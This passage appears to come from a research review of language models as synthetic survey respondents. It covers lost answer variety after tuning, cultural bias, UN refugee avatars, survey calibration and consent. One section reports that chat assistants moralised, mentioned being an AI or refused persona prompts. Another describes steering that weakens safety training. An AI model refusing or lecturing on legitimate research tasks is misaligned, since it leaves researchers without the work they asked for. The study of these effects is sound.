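| Survey answers (added after preference training) | 57.9% | 0.76 | 0.33 |

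Across all 12 countries, instruction tuning cut the spread ratio from 1.22 to 0.59 and raised accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. The gap between WEIRD and other countries also appeared during instruction tuning. Preference training restored a little of the lost variety, although it often reduces variety.

Survey training produced the most accurate of the 16 models that Ziaei tested, but it lowered the overall ratio of simulated to human spread to 0.50. The model's answers had 70% to 87% of the human spread for the WEIRD countries, but only 16% for Ethiopia and 11% for Nigeria. Yet the model matched 60.9% of Nigerians' answers and only 53.1% of Americans', so it would seem to simulate Nigerians better if judged only by accuracy.

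These accuracy figures are less impressive when compared with simple rules. Always giving the most common answer to each question matches 52.6% of people, more than any of the four versions matched before survey training. Giving the most common answer in each country matches 63.2%, although Ziaei took those answers from the test data, which raises the score slightly.

The base model's answers varied more than people's, and some of that variety was probably noise, so the base model isn't an ideal to return to. It also received a differently worded prompt because it can't follow chat instructions, which may explain part of the drop at the next stage.

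The pattern doesn't hold for every model either. For Qwen 3.5 9B, a smaller model from Alibaba, the spread ratios of WEIRD and other countries never differed by more than 0.08. When Ziaei trained it to reproduce people's survey answers, its accuracy rose from 38.4% to 52.9%, and its spread ratio fell only from 0.73 to 0.68. The survey-trained Tulu was instead trained with DPO, on pairs in which one person's real answer counted as better than another person's. The two models also differ in size and origin, but DPO lowered Qwen's spread ratio more than training it to reproduce answers did, to 0.62.

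The survey-trained Tulu's spread ratio also varied by topic. Averaged over the countries, it was 0.97 on confidence in religious institutions, 0.53 on homosexuality and 0 on wife-beating. The model gave the answer "never justifiable" for all 1,544 people who had answered the wife-beating question. In Kenya, the average human answer to that question was 3.44 on the ten-point scale, with a standard deviation of 2.95.

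### How much variety a best guess should lose

In the main test, each model gave its single most likely answer for each persona, so even a perfect model would lose some variety. Ziaei therefore estimated the spread ratio of an ideal predictor that gives the true average answer for each persona. The ratio averaged only 0.31 across the countries and questions.

The ideal predictor would have had a ratio of 0.41 for the United States. The model's ratio was 0.73, so it made Americans with different profiles differ more than the profiles justify. For Nigeria, the ideal was 0.31 and the model's ratio was 0.11. Ziaei concludes that the model ignored differences among Nigerians that their personas could have predicted.

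This conclusion may be too strong, because the ideal predictor gives averages, while a model that maximizes exact matches should give the most common answer. Suppose that 90% of older Nigerians and 60% of younger ones say that something is never justifiable. The two averages differ, but "never" is the best guess for anyone in either group, and a model that always gives it has a spread ratio of 0. The answers on wife-beating may have the same cause. Ziaei suggests that the model learned the socially desirable answer, but 79% of the people in the test gave that answer, so a model that maximizes exact matches would have given it too.

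Random sampling gives better evidence that the survey-trained Tulu had not learned how people disagree. At a temperature of 0, a model always gives its most likely answer. At 1, it draws answers according to its own probabilities, so a model that had learned how people disagree would give more varied answers. Tulu changed only 3.7% of its answers, and its spread ratio rose from 0.50 to 0.51. This means that it gave its most likely answer a probability of about 96% on average. It had become far too confident, since that answer was right only 58% of the time. The answers it simulated for Nigerians and Ethiopians had lost the most variety.

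### Attempts to bring the variety back

Ziaei next sent a random 5% of the questions to Qwen 3.5 9B and the rest to the survey-trained Tulu. On the people held back for this test, the spread ratio rose from 0.51 to 0.62. The Wasserstein distance fell slightly, from 0.54 to 0.51 steps, and accuracy fell from 58.3% to 57.0%. Nigeria's ratio rose from 0.13 to 0.36 and Kenya's from 0.25 to 0.37, so the simulated answers for both countries still varied much less than those of the real populations.

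The paper's "unaligned" Qwen model had already been instruction-tuned and lacked only the survey training, so the test doesn't show what mixing in a true base model would achieve. Qwen alone matched only 39% of answers, so part of the added variety was error. Giving simulated Nigerians random wrong answers, for example, would make their answers more varied but no closer to those of real Nigerians.

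Rewarding the model for realistic answers made its simulation worse. Ziaei gave Qwen a higher reward for answers that more people in the country had chosen, and the spread ratio fell to 0.21. If 60% of people choose "yes" and 40% choose "no", "yes" gets a reward of 1 and "no" gets 0.67, so the model gets the most reward by always answering "yes". A reward for matching the percentages would have to score a set of answers together, because a single answer can't be 60% "yes".

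Asking for percentages, which helped in earlier tests, had mixed results here. GPT-4o estimated how likely each answer was for a persona, and Ziaei drew one answer at random according to those estimates. This raised the spread ratio on wife-beating from 0 to 1.02, but on the importance of family, on which nearly everyone agrees, the ratio went to 2.02. The average across all questions rose from 0.61 to 1.34, and accuracy fell by about 12 points, partly because a random draw matches fewer people than a best guess.

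### A shift towards American opinion

Besides reducing the variety of a model's answers, training can move its average answers towards those of a particular country, as Ryan, Held and Yang found in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (2024). They compared nine small models from two families, Llama 2 and Mistral, before and after the later stages of training. The models answered 245 questions that people in the United States, China, Jordan, Brazil, Nigeria, Germany and Australia had also answered.

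Before the later training, Llama 2's default answers were 2.5 points closer to Nigerians' than to Americans' on a similarity scale of 0 to 100. Afterwards, they were 3.5 points closer to Americans'. Its answers were already closer to Americans' than to Jordanians' or Chinese people's, and those gaps grew from 0.3 to 4.5 points and from 1.4 to 3.1 points, respectively. The other models shifted similarly, while the gaps between Americans and both Germans and Australians stayed about the same.

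The base models may have been close to Nigerian opinion by accident rather than because they had learned it, since a base model's answers split almost evenly and can therefore resemble those of a divided population. Later training makes the answers more definite, so part of the shift may come from losing this resemblance. Even so, the more definite answers matched Americans' views better than Nigerians'.

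Ryan and colleagues also found that instruction tuning had a much larger effect than preference training on a different task, in which models read a transcript of a word game and guessed the secret word. Instruction tuning raised one model's accuracy by 29.3 points for American speakers of English, 20.3 for Nigerian speakers and 15.2 for Indian speakers. The base model had been almost equally accurate for all three groups, so these uneven gains widened the gap between them.

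Some opinions seem to change little in the later stages of training. Ryan and colleagues gave 554 opinion questions about countries to a reward model, which scores responses during preference training. Its ranking of countries closely matched that of Americans in a 2017 Gallup poll, with a rank correlation of 0.93. But training a language model with these scores did not give it the same ranking. Its answers about countries stayed close to those of its base model, probably because the preference training contained few questions of this kind. Later training may therefore do little to change how a model portrays a rarely discussed religion, even if the raters see that religion differently from the text the model first learned from.

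### Opinions that assistants avoid

People can give hostile answers to surveys, but companies train assistants to avoid hostility. Lyman and colleagues tested how this training affects simulated opinions by comparing the base version of each of six openly available models from Google, Meta and Mistral with the version its developer had trained as an assistant.

Each prompt gave the persona one trait, such as being Muslim, Christian, Jewish or atheist, and said whether the persona liked, disliked or felt neutral about a group. The model then had to state the persona's opinion of that group. A third of the prompts specified dislike. About a third of the base models' responses were negative, compared with only about 9% of the assistants'. The base models' opinions matched the prompt nearly 80% of the time, and the assistants' did so almost 20 percentage points less often. The two types of model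 behaved much more alike when the persona liked the group.

The assistants also stepped out of character. Given the same prompt as the base models, they moralised in about 40% of their responses and mentioned being an AI in two thirds. Instructing them not to do so reduced mentions of being an AI to almost a quarter, but made outright refusals more common. A survey simulated with such a model would overstate how tolerant religious groups are of one another, and dropping the refusals and lectures from the data would make the error worse.

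Base models aren't a simple solution. In another test, the models used the profiles of 1,322 Americans to list four words for each political party. Most base models wrote the four words and kept going, sometimes inventing further facts about the person or adding a new task. The assistants mostly stopped when they should, and almost none refused.

Neither type of model was better overall at reproducing the content of the lists. The assistants referred to social groups about as often as real people did, and the base models didn't. But the base models were too negative about the parties, and the assistants were too positive. Both types used too few extreme words, the assistants even fewer than the base models. Americans described Republicans more negatively than Democrats, and this difference largely disappeared in the assistants' lists. Lyman and colleagues conclude that researchers should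 test both types on the task they plan to use them for. Both tests concerned American groups and parties, so they don't show which type better simulates religious hostility elsewhere.

### God, ghosts and the minds of animals

Training a model to deny that it is conscious may change what it says about other minds and about God. Kim, Street and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs and values*, studied this in Llama 3 8B and two versions of Google's Gemma 2, all small models from 2024. They changed the models' internal activity in two ways while the models answered questions. One change weakened the effect of safety training, and the other made the models more inclined to describe themselves as conscious.

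The table shows average answers without a persona, before and after the first change. For God and the afterlife, −1 is the firmest disbelief and 1 is the firmest belief.

| Question | Normal models | Safety training weakened | Americans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do animals have minds? (0 to 10) | 4.04 | 5.59 | 6.25 |
| Do trees, mountains or the ocean have minds? (0 to 10) | 2.26 | 4.33 | 2.36 |
| Is there life after death? (−1 to 1) | −0.73 | −0.07 | 0.61 |
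| Does God exist? (−1 to 1) | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.58 |

Average belief in 13 mostly supernatural things, including ghosts, karma and astrology, rose from 1.20 to 1.63 on a scale from 0 to 3. Making the models more inclined to call themselves conscious had the same effects, most of them about twice as strong. Neither change significantly affected how much mind the models attributed to humans or how well they reasoned about what other people think. Kim and colleagues conclude that safety training lowers spiritual belief along with claims of consciousness because the models represent the two in related ways.

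The models behind these averages differ widely. Normal Llama rated the minds of trees, mountains and the like at 5.73, while the two Gemma models rated them at 0.76 and 0.41. The average of the three is close to the American average, but no single model's rating is. On a separate six-point scale for belief in God, the smaller Gemma model stayed at 5.00 throughout, so the reported increase came entirely from the other two. The paper lists six answer options for this question in one place and four in another.

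Weakening the models' safety training didn't always make them more humanlike. They then attributed nearly twice as much mind to nature as Americans did, and they moved further from Americans' views on whether cars, computers and televisions have minds.

A simpler explanation is that the changes made the models more likely to agree with anything, which would raise belief in God, werewolves and the free will of cars. The unchanged answers about humans are weak evidence against this, because those scores were already high. Kim and colleagues could test this explanation by reversing some of the questions, for example by asking whether death is the end of a person's existence. A model that had become more spiritual would agree with this less often, while one that had become more agreeable would agree more often.

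They also inferred the effect of safety training from what happened when they weakened it, without comparing survey answers from before and after the training. They compared Llama with its base version only on the model's internal activity. The later training had moved the pattern for attributing minds further from the pattern for refusing harmful requests. This fits their explanation but doesn't show how much any belief changed.

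Kim and colleagues tested three small models from two companies, so their results can't establish how the much larger models of 2026 behave. They also report that an earlier side effect, a loss of skill at reasoning about other minds, disappeared in newer models. But their results make it plausible that training aimed at one belief can unintentionally shift others. The shift matters less for simulations if a persona can undo it. A model whose default answers express doubt that rivers have minds may still answer correctly for a community that regards a river as a living ancestor. The study didn't test this, because it used no personas and only American respondents.

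### Training on survey answers

Survey training can teach a model the full distribution of a country's answers instead of pushing it towards the most common one. In *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained seven models this way on WVS data from 46 countries. If 15% of people choose A and 29% choose B, the model learns to give the letters A and B those probabilities.

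They then tested the models on eight African countries, on new questions, and on both together. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B Instruct. The score is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, so 1 is a perfect match. As a check, the researchers replaced the country in the prompt with a different one chosen at random.

| Test | Before training | After training, wrong country named | After training, right country named |
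|---|---|---|---|
| African countries, familiar questions | 0.650 | 0.826 | 0.881 |
| Familiar countries, new questions | 0.585 | 0.756 | 0.777 |
| African countries, new questions | 0.589 | 0.751 | 0.783 |

New countries were much easier for the model than new questions. This makes sense, because the model had not learned any country's answers to a new question. For a new country such as Kenya, it had already learned how people in 46 other countries answered the same questions, and Kenyans' answers are unlikely to be completely different.

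Most of the improvement didn't depend on the country. On familiar questions in Africa, naming the wrong country still gave about three quarters of the gain, and on new questions it gave more than four fifths. The models had mainly learned how people in general answer surveys. The remaining gain, a few hundredths, shows some knowledge of particular countries, though the World Values Survey results for Nigeria or Egypt may already have been in the models' pretraining data.

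The training also improved the model's performance on a different survey, Pew's Global Attitudes Survey. For a set of middle-income countries, it picked the most common answer in 57% of cases, up from 45% before training. But its answers still varied less between countries than people's answers do, and less than they had before training. A correction can also reduce accuracy for some populations, as when the Polish model Bielik became more accurate about Americans but less accurate about the Chinese.

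Cao and colleagues used the 35 questions on religious and ethical values to monitor training rather than to test the model. Their results therefore don't show how well a model predicts religious answers in a country it hasn't trained on, though the data to test this already exist.

### When the sample is the better answer

A researcher with enough survey answers to train a model could report those answers instead. Huang, Li and Shao (2025), in *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions*, used this as the baseline a trained model had to beat. They took small samples from five surveys (two rounds of the European Social Survey, the WVS and two Chinese surveys) and tried to estimate how groups defined by traits such as age and sex answered in the full survey.

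Averaged over the five surveys, the small sample alone had a Wasserstein distance of 0.135 steps from the full results. Models that had seen no answers were much farther away, at 0.81 to 0.95. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced the distance to between 0.119 and 0.139, depending on the model, which is hardly better than the sample alone.

Huang and colleagues' own method, distribution shift alignment, reduced it to between 0.103 and 0.113. The model first learns the distribution of answers in each group, then how the answers shift when one trait changes and the others stay the same, for example between rural and urban people who are otherwise alike. By combining many such pairs, it can improve its estimate for a group with only a dozen respondents. Huang and colleagues calculate that this cuts the number of real answers needed for a given accuracy by 53% to 69%.

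The method assumes that a trait has the same effect whatever the person's other traits are. This assumption may often fail for religion. For example, education might be associated with weaker belief among one country's Christians and stronger belief among its Muslims, and averaging the two effects would misrepresent both groups. The main comparison also leaves out ordinary regression, which likewise uses information from large groups to improve estimates for small ones and doesn't need a language model.

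The method helped much less on the new countries and questions that Cao and colleagues had used, where the model gets no sample from the target. For the largest model, Qwen3 32B, it reduced the Jensen–Shannon divergence from 0.179 to 0.169 in new countries and from 0.200 to 0.183 on new questions. When both were new, the divergence fell only from 0.185 to 0.180. The large savings therefore apply to surveys that have already started, not to populations nobody has interviewed.

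### Populations built from real people's values

Survey data can also improve a simulation without further training. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (Abels, Fernandez Domingos et al., 2026) turned real respondents' answers to the WVS questions behind the cultural map into short descriptions of what each person values. The model answered other questions as many of these people, and the researchers averaged its probabilities to estimate national opinion.

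They tested models from several companies on ten places, most of them at the edges of the cultural map, including Ghana, Jordan, Moldova, Japan and Sweden. For most combinations of model and country, the value descriptions predicted average answers better than the country's name or a demographic profile did. The gains were largest for countries the models had simulated badly, such as Ghana. Adding nationality to the value descriptions helped only a little more.

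The simulated answers still varied too little. Raising the temperature spreads them out but also pulls the average towards the middle of the scale, so Abels and colleagues added a correction that keeps the average fixed:

qₖ ∝ pₖ^(1/T) × exp(β rₖ)

Here pₖ is the model's original probability for option k, rₖ is the option's position on the scale, T is the temperature, qₖ is the new probability, and β is the number that restores the original average. The table shows the effect of setting T to 2 on an invented set of answers on a five-point scale.

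| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 1.0% | 4.0% | 15.0% | 60.0% | 20.0% | 3.94 | 0.77 |
| Higher temperature only | 5.2% | 10.5% | 20.3% | 40.6% | 23.4% | 3.66 | 1.10 |
| Higher temperature, average kept | 2.6% | 6.6% | 16.6% | 42.6% | 31.6% | 3.94 | 0.99 |

Abels and colleagues chose the temperature for each question using real answers to the other questions. The spread of the corrected answers was much closer to the spread of people's answers. But the correction can't fix a wrong average, and it doesn't identify the dissenters. It raises the probability of unusual answers by the same formula for every persona.

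A model given value descriptions may also be partly repeating a person's known answers rather than predicting new ones. In *ExpertIVS*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) had language models write detailed profiles of 480 people in 12 countries from their WVS answers. Models given these profiles reproduced 90.8% of the people's answers, counting an answer as correct if it leaned the same way. Because the profiles summarised the same answers, this figure mainly measures how much information the summaries preserved. When the researchers left out one area of values and asked the model to predict it from the rest, the profiles improved accuracy by 5.3% over an earlier method that listed the person's answers as sentences.

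Abels and colleagues avoided this problem by testing on questions that were not in the descriptions. Their method still needs real people from the country it simulates, but not necessarily many, because accuracy improved quickly with the first few personas and then levelled off. A short survey of values might therefore be enough to estimate a country's average opinion on many other questions. It is less clear whether this would work for a religious minority, because the study compared whole countries, not the religious groups within them.

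## Synthetic respondents in policy research

Training a model on survey answers and building personas from people's values both need answers from real people. But ministries and aid agencies have the strongest reason to use synthetic respondents where no such answers exist and nobody can check the simulation, such as in a war zone, during an epidemic, or for a religious minority too small to show up in national polls.

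Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues (2026) note in *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* that online panels of real people are still fairly cheap. The financial incentive to simulate respondents is therefore strongest for populations that are expensive to reach, and Rothschild and colleagues think simulation is probably least accurate for them. This is a judgement they haven't measured, but it is plausible because people who are hard to interview also tend to leave less text for models to learn from.

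Policy researchers also ask about proposals that are new to the public. *Your Polls On ChatGPT* (Morris, 2025) compared a survey of 1,500 American adults with simulations of the same people. One question was whether to limit cities' power to restrict house building, a proposal that Morris expected to be missing from the model's training text. Among real people, 28% wanted to limit that power, 43% wanted to keep it and 29% didn't know. In the simulation, 59% wanted to limit it, 41% wanted to keep it and nobody was unsure. A housing ministry relying on the simulation would have wrongly concluded that most people supported the proposal. This is only one question, and Verasight, which ran the survey and published the report, sells surveys of real people.

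### A test in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates

*Beyond WEIRD* (2025) used GPT-4 to simulate survey participants from the United States, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and compared their answers with those of real participants. The policy questions covered sustainability, financial literacy and women's participation in the workforce. Strategy&, a consulting firm, presents the study as its own in *Generative AI to augment behavioral research* and says the aim was to find out whether models could replace people in tests of behavioural policies.

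On average, the simulated answers were reasonably similar to the real ones in all three countries, but over the full set of questions the correlations tended to be weaker in the two Gulf states. The simulated participants were also more progressive and more financially literate than the real ones in all three countries, though the gap was smaller in the Gulf.

One simulation can have a smaller bias than another and still correlate less well with people's answers. The table shows two invented simulations of the share of people who agree with each of four statements.

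| Statement | People | Simulation A | Simulation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| 2 | 40% | 50% | 30% |
| 3 | 60% | 70% | 50% |
| 4 | 70% | 80% | 70% |
| Average error | | +10 points | 0 |
| Correlation with people | | 1.00 | 0.67 |

Simulation A is always 10 points too high, so a researcher who knew this could subtract 10 from every figure. Simulation B's errors average out to zero but vary from figure to figure, so no single adjustment would correct them. The Gulf simulations' errors were more like B's than the American simulation's were.

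The overly positive answers could also mislead policymakers. A government that wants more women in paid work needs to know how many people object, and simulated respondents who are more progressive than the real population would understate the opposition. If they were also more financially literate, the simulation would hide the need for financial education.

### A simulated refugee and a simulated commander

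In 2025 the United Nations University's Centre for Policy Research built two video avatars that answer users' questions. Amina represents a Sudanese refugee in the Metche camp in Chad. Abdalla represents a commander in the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group that many of the refugees fled.

*Does the United Nations need agents?* (Albrecht, 2025) explains how the avatars work. For each avatar, an automated system collects dozens of surveys, reports and articles, along with folklore, religious texts, local news and social media posts. When a user asks a question, the system finds the relevant passages and a language model uses them to write the reply.

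Albrecht tested Amina on 20 questions from four surveys that the system had not collected. A reply counted as correct if it matched the most common answer among the refugees, and 16 did.

This score of 80% is less impressive than it looks, because always answering yes would have beaten the avatar, Amina, on the twelve yes-or-no questions. Yes was the most common answer to ten of them, and Amina got eight right. Two of the avatar's four mistakes were about schooling. It said that it had received an education, although 77% of the women surveyed had not, and that its children had gone to school in Sudan in 2023, although 54% of households said theirs had not.

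The marking was lenient in places. When asked which of four dangers it had met on the journey, the avatar, Amina, named three. This counted as correct because the three included the most common danger, which 36% of refugees had reported. Amina also said that "nearly 90 per cent" of the refugees were women and children. The survey gives the same figure, so the avatar had probably got it from another source.

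Most of the questions were about living conditions, and none was about religion or moral values. An avatar that speaks for one person also can't show disagreement. In one survey, 57% of households said they had fled mainly because of insecurity, while 41% mentioned leaving as a precaution, but an aid worker who asked the avatar Amina would hear only about the violence.

Albrecht judged the Abdalla avatar by reading a practice negotiation about aid convoys. The avatar insisted on military escorts, but it also welcomed a monitoring scheme without soldiers and proposed joint inspections with neutral observers. Albrecht sees this as the pragmatism of a real commander. It could also result from the training that makes assistants polite, which Lyman and colleagues found to soften hostile opinions in simulations. Human Rights Watch and others have accused the Rapid Support Forces of crimes against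 humanity, so a negotiator who had practised with an agreeable avatar might be badly prepared for a real commander. Albrecht also warns that an inaccurate avatar could teach negotiators the wrong approach.

The main argument for Amina is that simulated answers may be better than no data. During the 2014–2016 Ebola epidemic in West Africa, for example, interviews were dangerous and slow. Albrecht adds that real surveys also have errors. Aid agencies often rely on untrained interpreters, and people who need aid may say whatever they think will help them get it.

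These are real problems, but an avatar that learns from such surveys would repeat many of their errors. Albrecht also had four surveys of Sudanese refugees to test Amina against, and an agency could have read those instead of asking the avatar. But in a crisis that nobody had studied, the avatar would have little data to draw on.

The institute presented the avatars at a workshop in May 2025, where agencies such as the UN Development Programme also described possible uses, according to SCTY (2025). *The role of AI Agents in humanitarian action* (Albrecht, 2025) reports that one participant asked why anyone would present refugees as AI creations when millions of real refugees can tell their own stories. Others feared that the avatars would play down suffering or distance officials from the people affected. But participants also saw promise in using the avatars to help aid workers examine their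 assumptions before meeting a community. 404 Media's *The UN Made AI-Generated Refugees* pointed to the irony of using an inhuman technology for this purpose when the UN itself calls the dehumanisation of refugees a major problem.

Albrecht describes the avatars as a pilot, not a ready solution, and reports no aid decision or real negotiation that relied on them.

### What pollsters are testing

Pollsters also struggle to reach people. Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* estimates that roughly 0.5% to 2% of Americans complete an interview when a pollster calls or texts.

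Gallup has begun a trial with Simile, a company founded by Stanford researchers who pioneered simulations based on long interviews. Marlar and Ritter report in *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses* that about 1,000 members of Gallup's American panel have given in-depth interviews since autumn 2025. Simile uses each person's interview and survey answers to create a synthetic respondent, and Gallup compares the simulated answers with those of its real panel.

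Marlar and Ritter write that early results for the general population were close enough to justify more research, particularly on topics that the interviews had covered, but they give no figures. Gallup is still testing how quickly accuracy falls as questions move away from those topics and as the interviews age. It says it will not use simulated answers in its published estimates or to replace real people in its tracking surveys. Like the UN institute, Gallup reports a test but no policy decision.

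Gallup mentions studying hard-to-reach populations as a possible use of synthetic respondents. But its method starts with a long interview with each person, so Gallup would first have to interview some people from those populations.

Other survey companies are more firmly opposed. GeoPoll considers it neither ethical nor accurate to replace fieldwork with simulations, especially when decisions about policy, investment or aid depend on the results. In *What is "Synthetic Sample"*, Verian promises to keep real voices at the centre of public policy research. Both companies have a commercial interest in surveys of real people.

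### Correcting a simulation with a small survey

A small survey can correct a large simulation. Suppose a ministry wants to know how many adults support a new divorce law and has the age, sex, region and religion of 10,000 randomly chosen adults.

1. A model simulates an answer for each of the 10,000, and 62% of the simulated answers support the law.
2. The ministry interviews another 400 adults, chosen at random from the same population. Of these, 44% support the law.
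3. The model simulates the same 400 people, and 60% of these simulated answers support the law. The model has therefore overstated support by 16 points.
4. The ministry subtracts this error from the large simulation: 62 − 16 = 46%.

The calculation can also start from the real answers: 44 + (62 − 60) = 46. The model adds only two points to the ministry's estimate, because it predicted 62% support among the 10,000 and 60% among the 400. If it had overstated everyone's support by another 10 points, those figures would be 72% and 70%, and the result would still be 46%.

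If the model can't tell supporters from opponents, those two points are just noise. Statisticians therefore give the adjustment a weight, λ, between 0 and 1:

corrected estimate = average of real answers + λ × (simulated average in the large group − simulated average in the small sample)

With λ at 0.3, the ministry's estimate would be 44 + 0.3 × 2 = 44.6%.

*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo et al., 2026) tested this correction on three American survey questions about how many calories people eat, whether they live better than their parents did, and how well Supreme Court justices keep politics out of their decisions. It used four language models and four ways of prompting or training them.

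The paper's summary reports biases of 24% to 86% before correction, where bias is the gap between the estimate and the true average as a percentage of the true average. The 24% comes from a comparison method that used no language model, but reused people's diet from the previous day and picked random answers to the other two questions. The language models' average biases ranged from 35% to 86%. After a correction with 100 real answers and a well-chosen λ, the range was 2.8% to 5.4%.

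The improvement comes almost entirely from the real answers. A random sample of 100 people gives an unbiased estimate without any model, so a simulation can only add precision. Krsteski and colleagues measured the added precision as the number of extra interviews that would have had the same effect. Averaged over the three questions, the gain was between 1% and 7%, depending on the method. The best single result was 14%, which made 100 interviews as informative as 114. The best values of the weight λ were small, averaging from 0.05 to 0.3. With λ fixed at 1, the simulation reduced precision, making 100 interviews only as informative as 57 to 68.

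The possible gain depends on how well the simulation matches individual people's answers, even if the ministry only wants a national total. With a very large simulation, the best weight multiplies the effective number of interviews by 1/(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between real and simulated answers across people. Suchecki and Florès found a correlation of 0.28 for one model, which would make 100 interviews as informative as about 109. Doubling the effective number would require a correlation of 0.71.

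Predictions based on earlier rounds of the same survey may help more. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) treated the 2017 round of a large American health survey as the full population and repeatedly drew samples of 10% from it. Combining the sampled answers with predictions from a model trained on earlier rounds reduced the random variation in estimates of exercise frequency by 20% to 32%. The predictions alone could be biased, and adding more of them didn't help. The correction also had to follow the survey's design. For example, if a survey deliberately interviews extra members of a minority, the correction must give each of them less weight, as the survey's own estimates do.

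Populations with the longest survey records stand to gain the most from this method, which can't be used at all for populations that nobody has surveyed.

### Why a correction may not work elsewhere

A correction estimated in one population can make results worse in another. Suppose the ministry also wants a figure for a province where it has done no interviews. The model predicts 35% support there, and the ministry subtracts the same 16 points and reports 19%. If true support is 40%, the correction has increased the underestimate from 5 points to 21.

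The Gulf results show that this risk is real. The simulated Americans were too progressive by a larger margin than the simulated Saudis and Emiratis, so subtracting the American error would tend to make the Gulf estimates too conservative.

The same thing can happen within a country. Suppose a model overstates support by 10 points among the 90% of people who belong to the main religion and understates it by 30 points among the other 10%. It then overstates national support by 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 30 = 6 points. Subtracting 6 points from both groups' estimates makes the national total correct, but leaves the minority estimate 36 points too low. Simulations tend to lose minority views, and this correction would make the loss harder to notice because the total would be accurate.

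Krsteski and colleagues found a milder case in the diet survey. Correcting the overall average reduced the bias for men from 13.9% to 8.7% but raised it for women from 4.6% to 7.3%. All their tests were in English and in the United States, and they call for tests in other languages and cultures before anyone draws global conclusions.

A correction can also fail if the small survey reaches an unrepresentative group. If an agency can interview only refugees who have phones, and they differ from the rest, the corrected estimate will describe refugees with phones rather than all refugees. A correction can also become outdated, because companies update their models without notice and an error measured in spring may have changed by autumn.

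Still, Hullman and colleagues point out that this kind of calibration comes with a statistical guarantee if its assumptions hold, unlike checking a model in one setting and then trusting it in another.

### Trying out questions before a survey

Simulated answers don't have to be as accurate if real people will answer the same questions afterwards. This is the main argument for using them to prepare surveys, and critics of replacing human respondents entirely often accept it. Rothschild and colleagues describe how a model can fill in a questionnaire many times under different personas to find combinations of answers that lead to a dead end or skip a necessary question. Finding these faults early can save a lot of money, since Gligorić, a co-author of the study of corrections, puts the cost of a four-week survey at $20,000.

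Hullman and colleagues see a similar role for simulation in choosing hypotheses. A team with twenty ways to explain a vaccination programme could simulate reactions to all of them and test the three most promising on people. If the simulation is wrong, the team has wasted an experiment but hasn't misled anyone about public opinion. Albrecht suggests that aid workers could consult an avatar before they write a questionnaire, since they may otherwise build their own assumptions into it.

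A simulation can still do damage at this stage by influencing which questions a survey asks. If it gave no hint that many Chinese people without a formal religion make offerings to their ancestors, a survey team might not ask about it, and real respondents could not correct the mistake. In earlier tests, models also picked the wrong group to target, which is a reason to keep a group in a survey even if its simulated answers look unremarkable.

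Models are also a poor guide to whether people will understand a question. In Morris's test, 29% of real respondents didn't know what to think about the building rules, but no synthetic respondent gave that answer. A simulated pretest would have missed the most useful finding, that the proposal needed explaining. A few interviews with people from the population would probably have revealed it.

### Professional standards and consent

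The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) commissioned the report by Rothschild and colleagues, and its council accepted it in 2026, but the opinions are the authors' own. They rate synthetic respondents as the riskiest of the main uses of AI in surveys, particularly when used for more than clearly labelled pretests, pilots and exploratory work. They avoid the term "synthetic sample" because the method doesn't sample anyone. They say researchers who replace people with synthetic respondents should ideally include at least some real respondents for comparison, and should disclose what they used AI for, how many humans took part and how they checked the results.

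The ICC/ESOMAR (2025) code, which binds members of the market research association ESOMAR, defines an individual as a human being, as distinct from a synthetic persona. According to Research World's *Why The ICC/Esomar Code Will Matter More Than Ever In 2026*, the code requires researchers to disclose the role of AI and to tell the public if published findings rest on synthetic data. A minister can learn from these disclosures that a figure is simulated, but not whether it is accurate.

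Synthetic respondents also raise questions of consent, because many rely on real people's answers. Courtright's *Code in Action* applies the code of the Insights Association, an American trade body, to this problem. People who answer a survey may not expect their answers to be used to create simulated respondents, so consent forms should mention this use, and researchers should think carefully before using older data collected without such a clause. For example, refugees who described their food supplies to an aid agency probably didn't expect their answers to be used to create an avatar.

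The ICC/ESOMAR code lets people withdraw at any time and requires researchers to delete their data where this is feasible. Deleting someone's data is simple enough if a model only reads their interview transcript when it answers a question, but much harder if the model has already been trained on the transcript.

Individual consent doesn't settle who may speak for a group. Albrecht recommends that refugee-led organisations from Darfur have the power to approve or change an avatar such as Amina, not just the right to be consulted. This would give refugees some control, but approval by representatives also has a weakness, especially for religious communities. Religious leaders might reject a simulation because it accurately includes members who doubt that God exists or who accept divorce. To avoid this, an agency would have to seek the views of ordinary members, including dissenters, and if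 it can reach them, it can survey them directly.

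## Whose views enter the feedback used to align models

The companies that build language models also have to choose between asking people and simulating them. They train models on alignment feedback, which consists of judgments about which answers are better. Human raters supply some of this feedback. Companies also write principles that other models apply to answers, and some researchers now generate ratings from simulated people. The views of a religious population can be left out at any of these points without anyone noticing.

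### Human raters

Early feedback datasets recorded little about the people who gave the feedback. One from Anthropic contains 169,352 comparisons from 115 people and doesn't show who made which choice, according to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025).

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, linked every rating to a profile of the rater. In late 2023, 1,500 English-speaking people born in 75 countries filled in a survey, and most then talked to a selection of 21 models and rated the answers. Participants described their religion in their own words, and the researchers sorted the 137 different descriptions into categories.

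Just over half of PRISM's participants had no religion, and another 5% were agnostic. By comparison, 75% to 80% of the world's population identifies with a religion, according to a figure that Wingate and colleagues cite. About a third of the participants were Christian, but only 31 were Muslim, 12 were Buddhist and fewer than ten were Hindu, so the dataset provides little evidence about most religions. The United States and Britain accounted for 42% of the participants, and 50 people came from the Middle East.

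It does show that believers and non-believers ask models some of the same questions. In one cluster of near-identical prompts, seven religious and seven non-religious people asked whether God exists. Even when people asked the same thing, they often preferred different answers.

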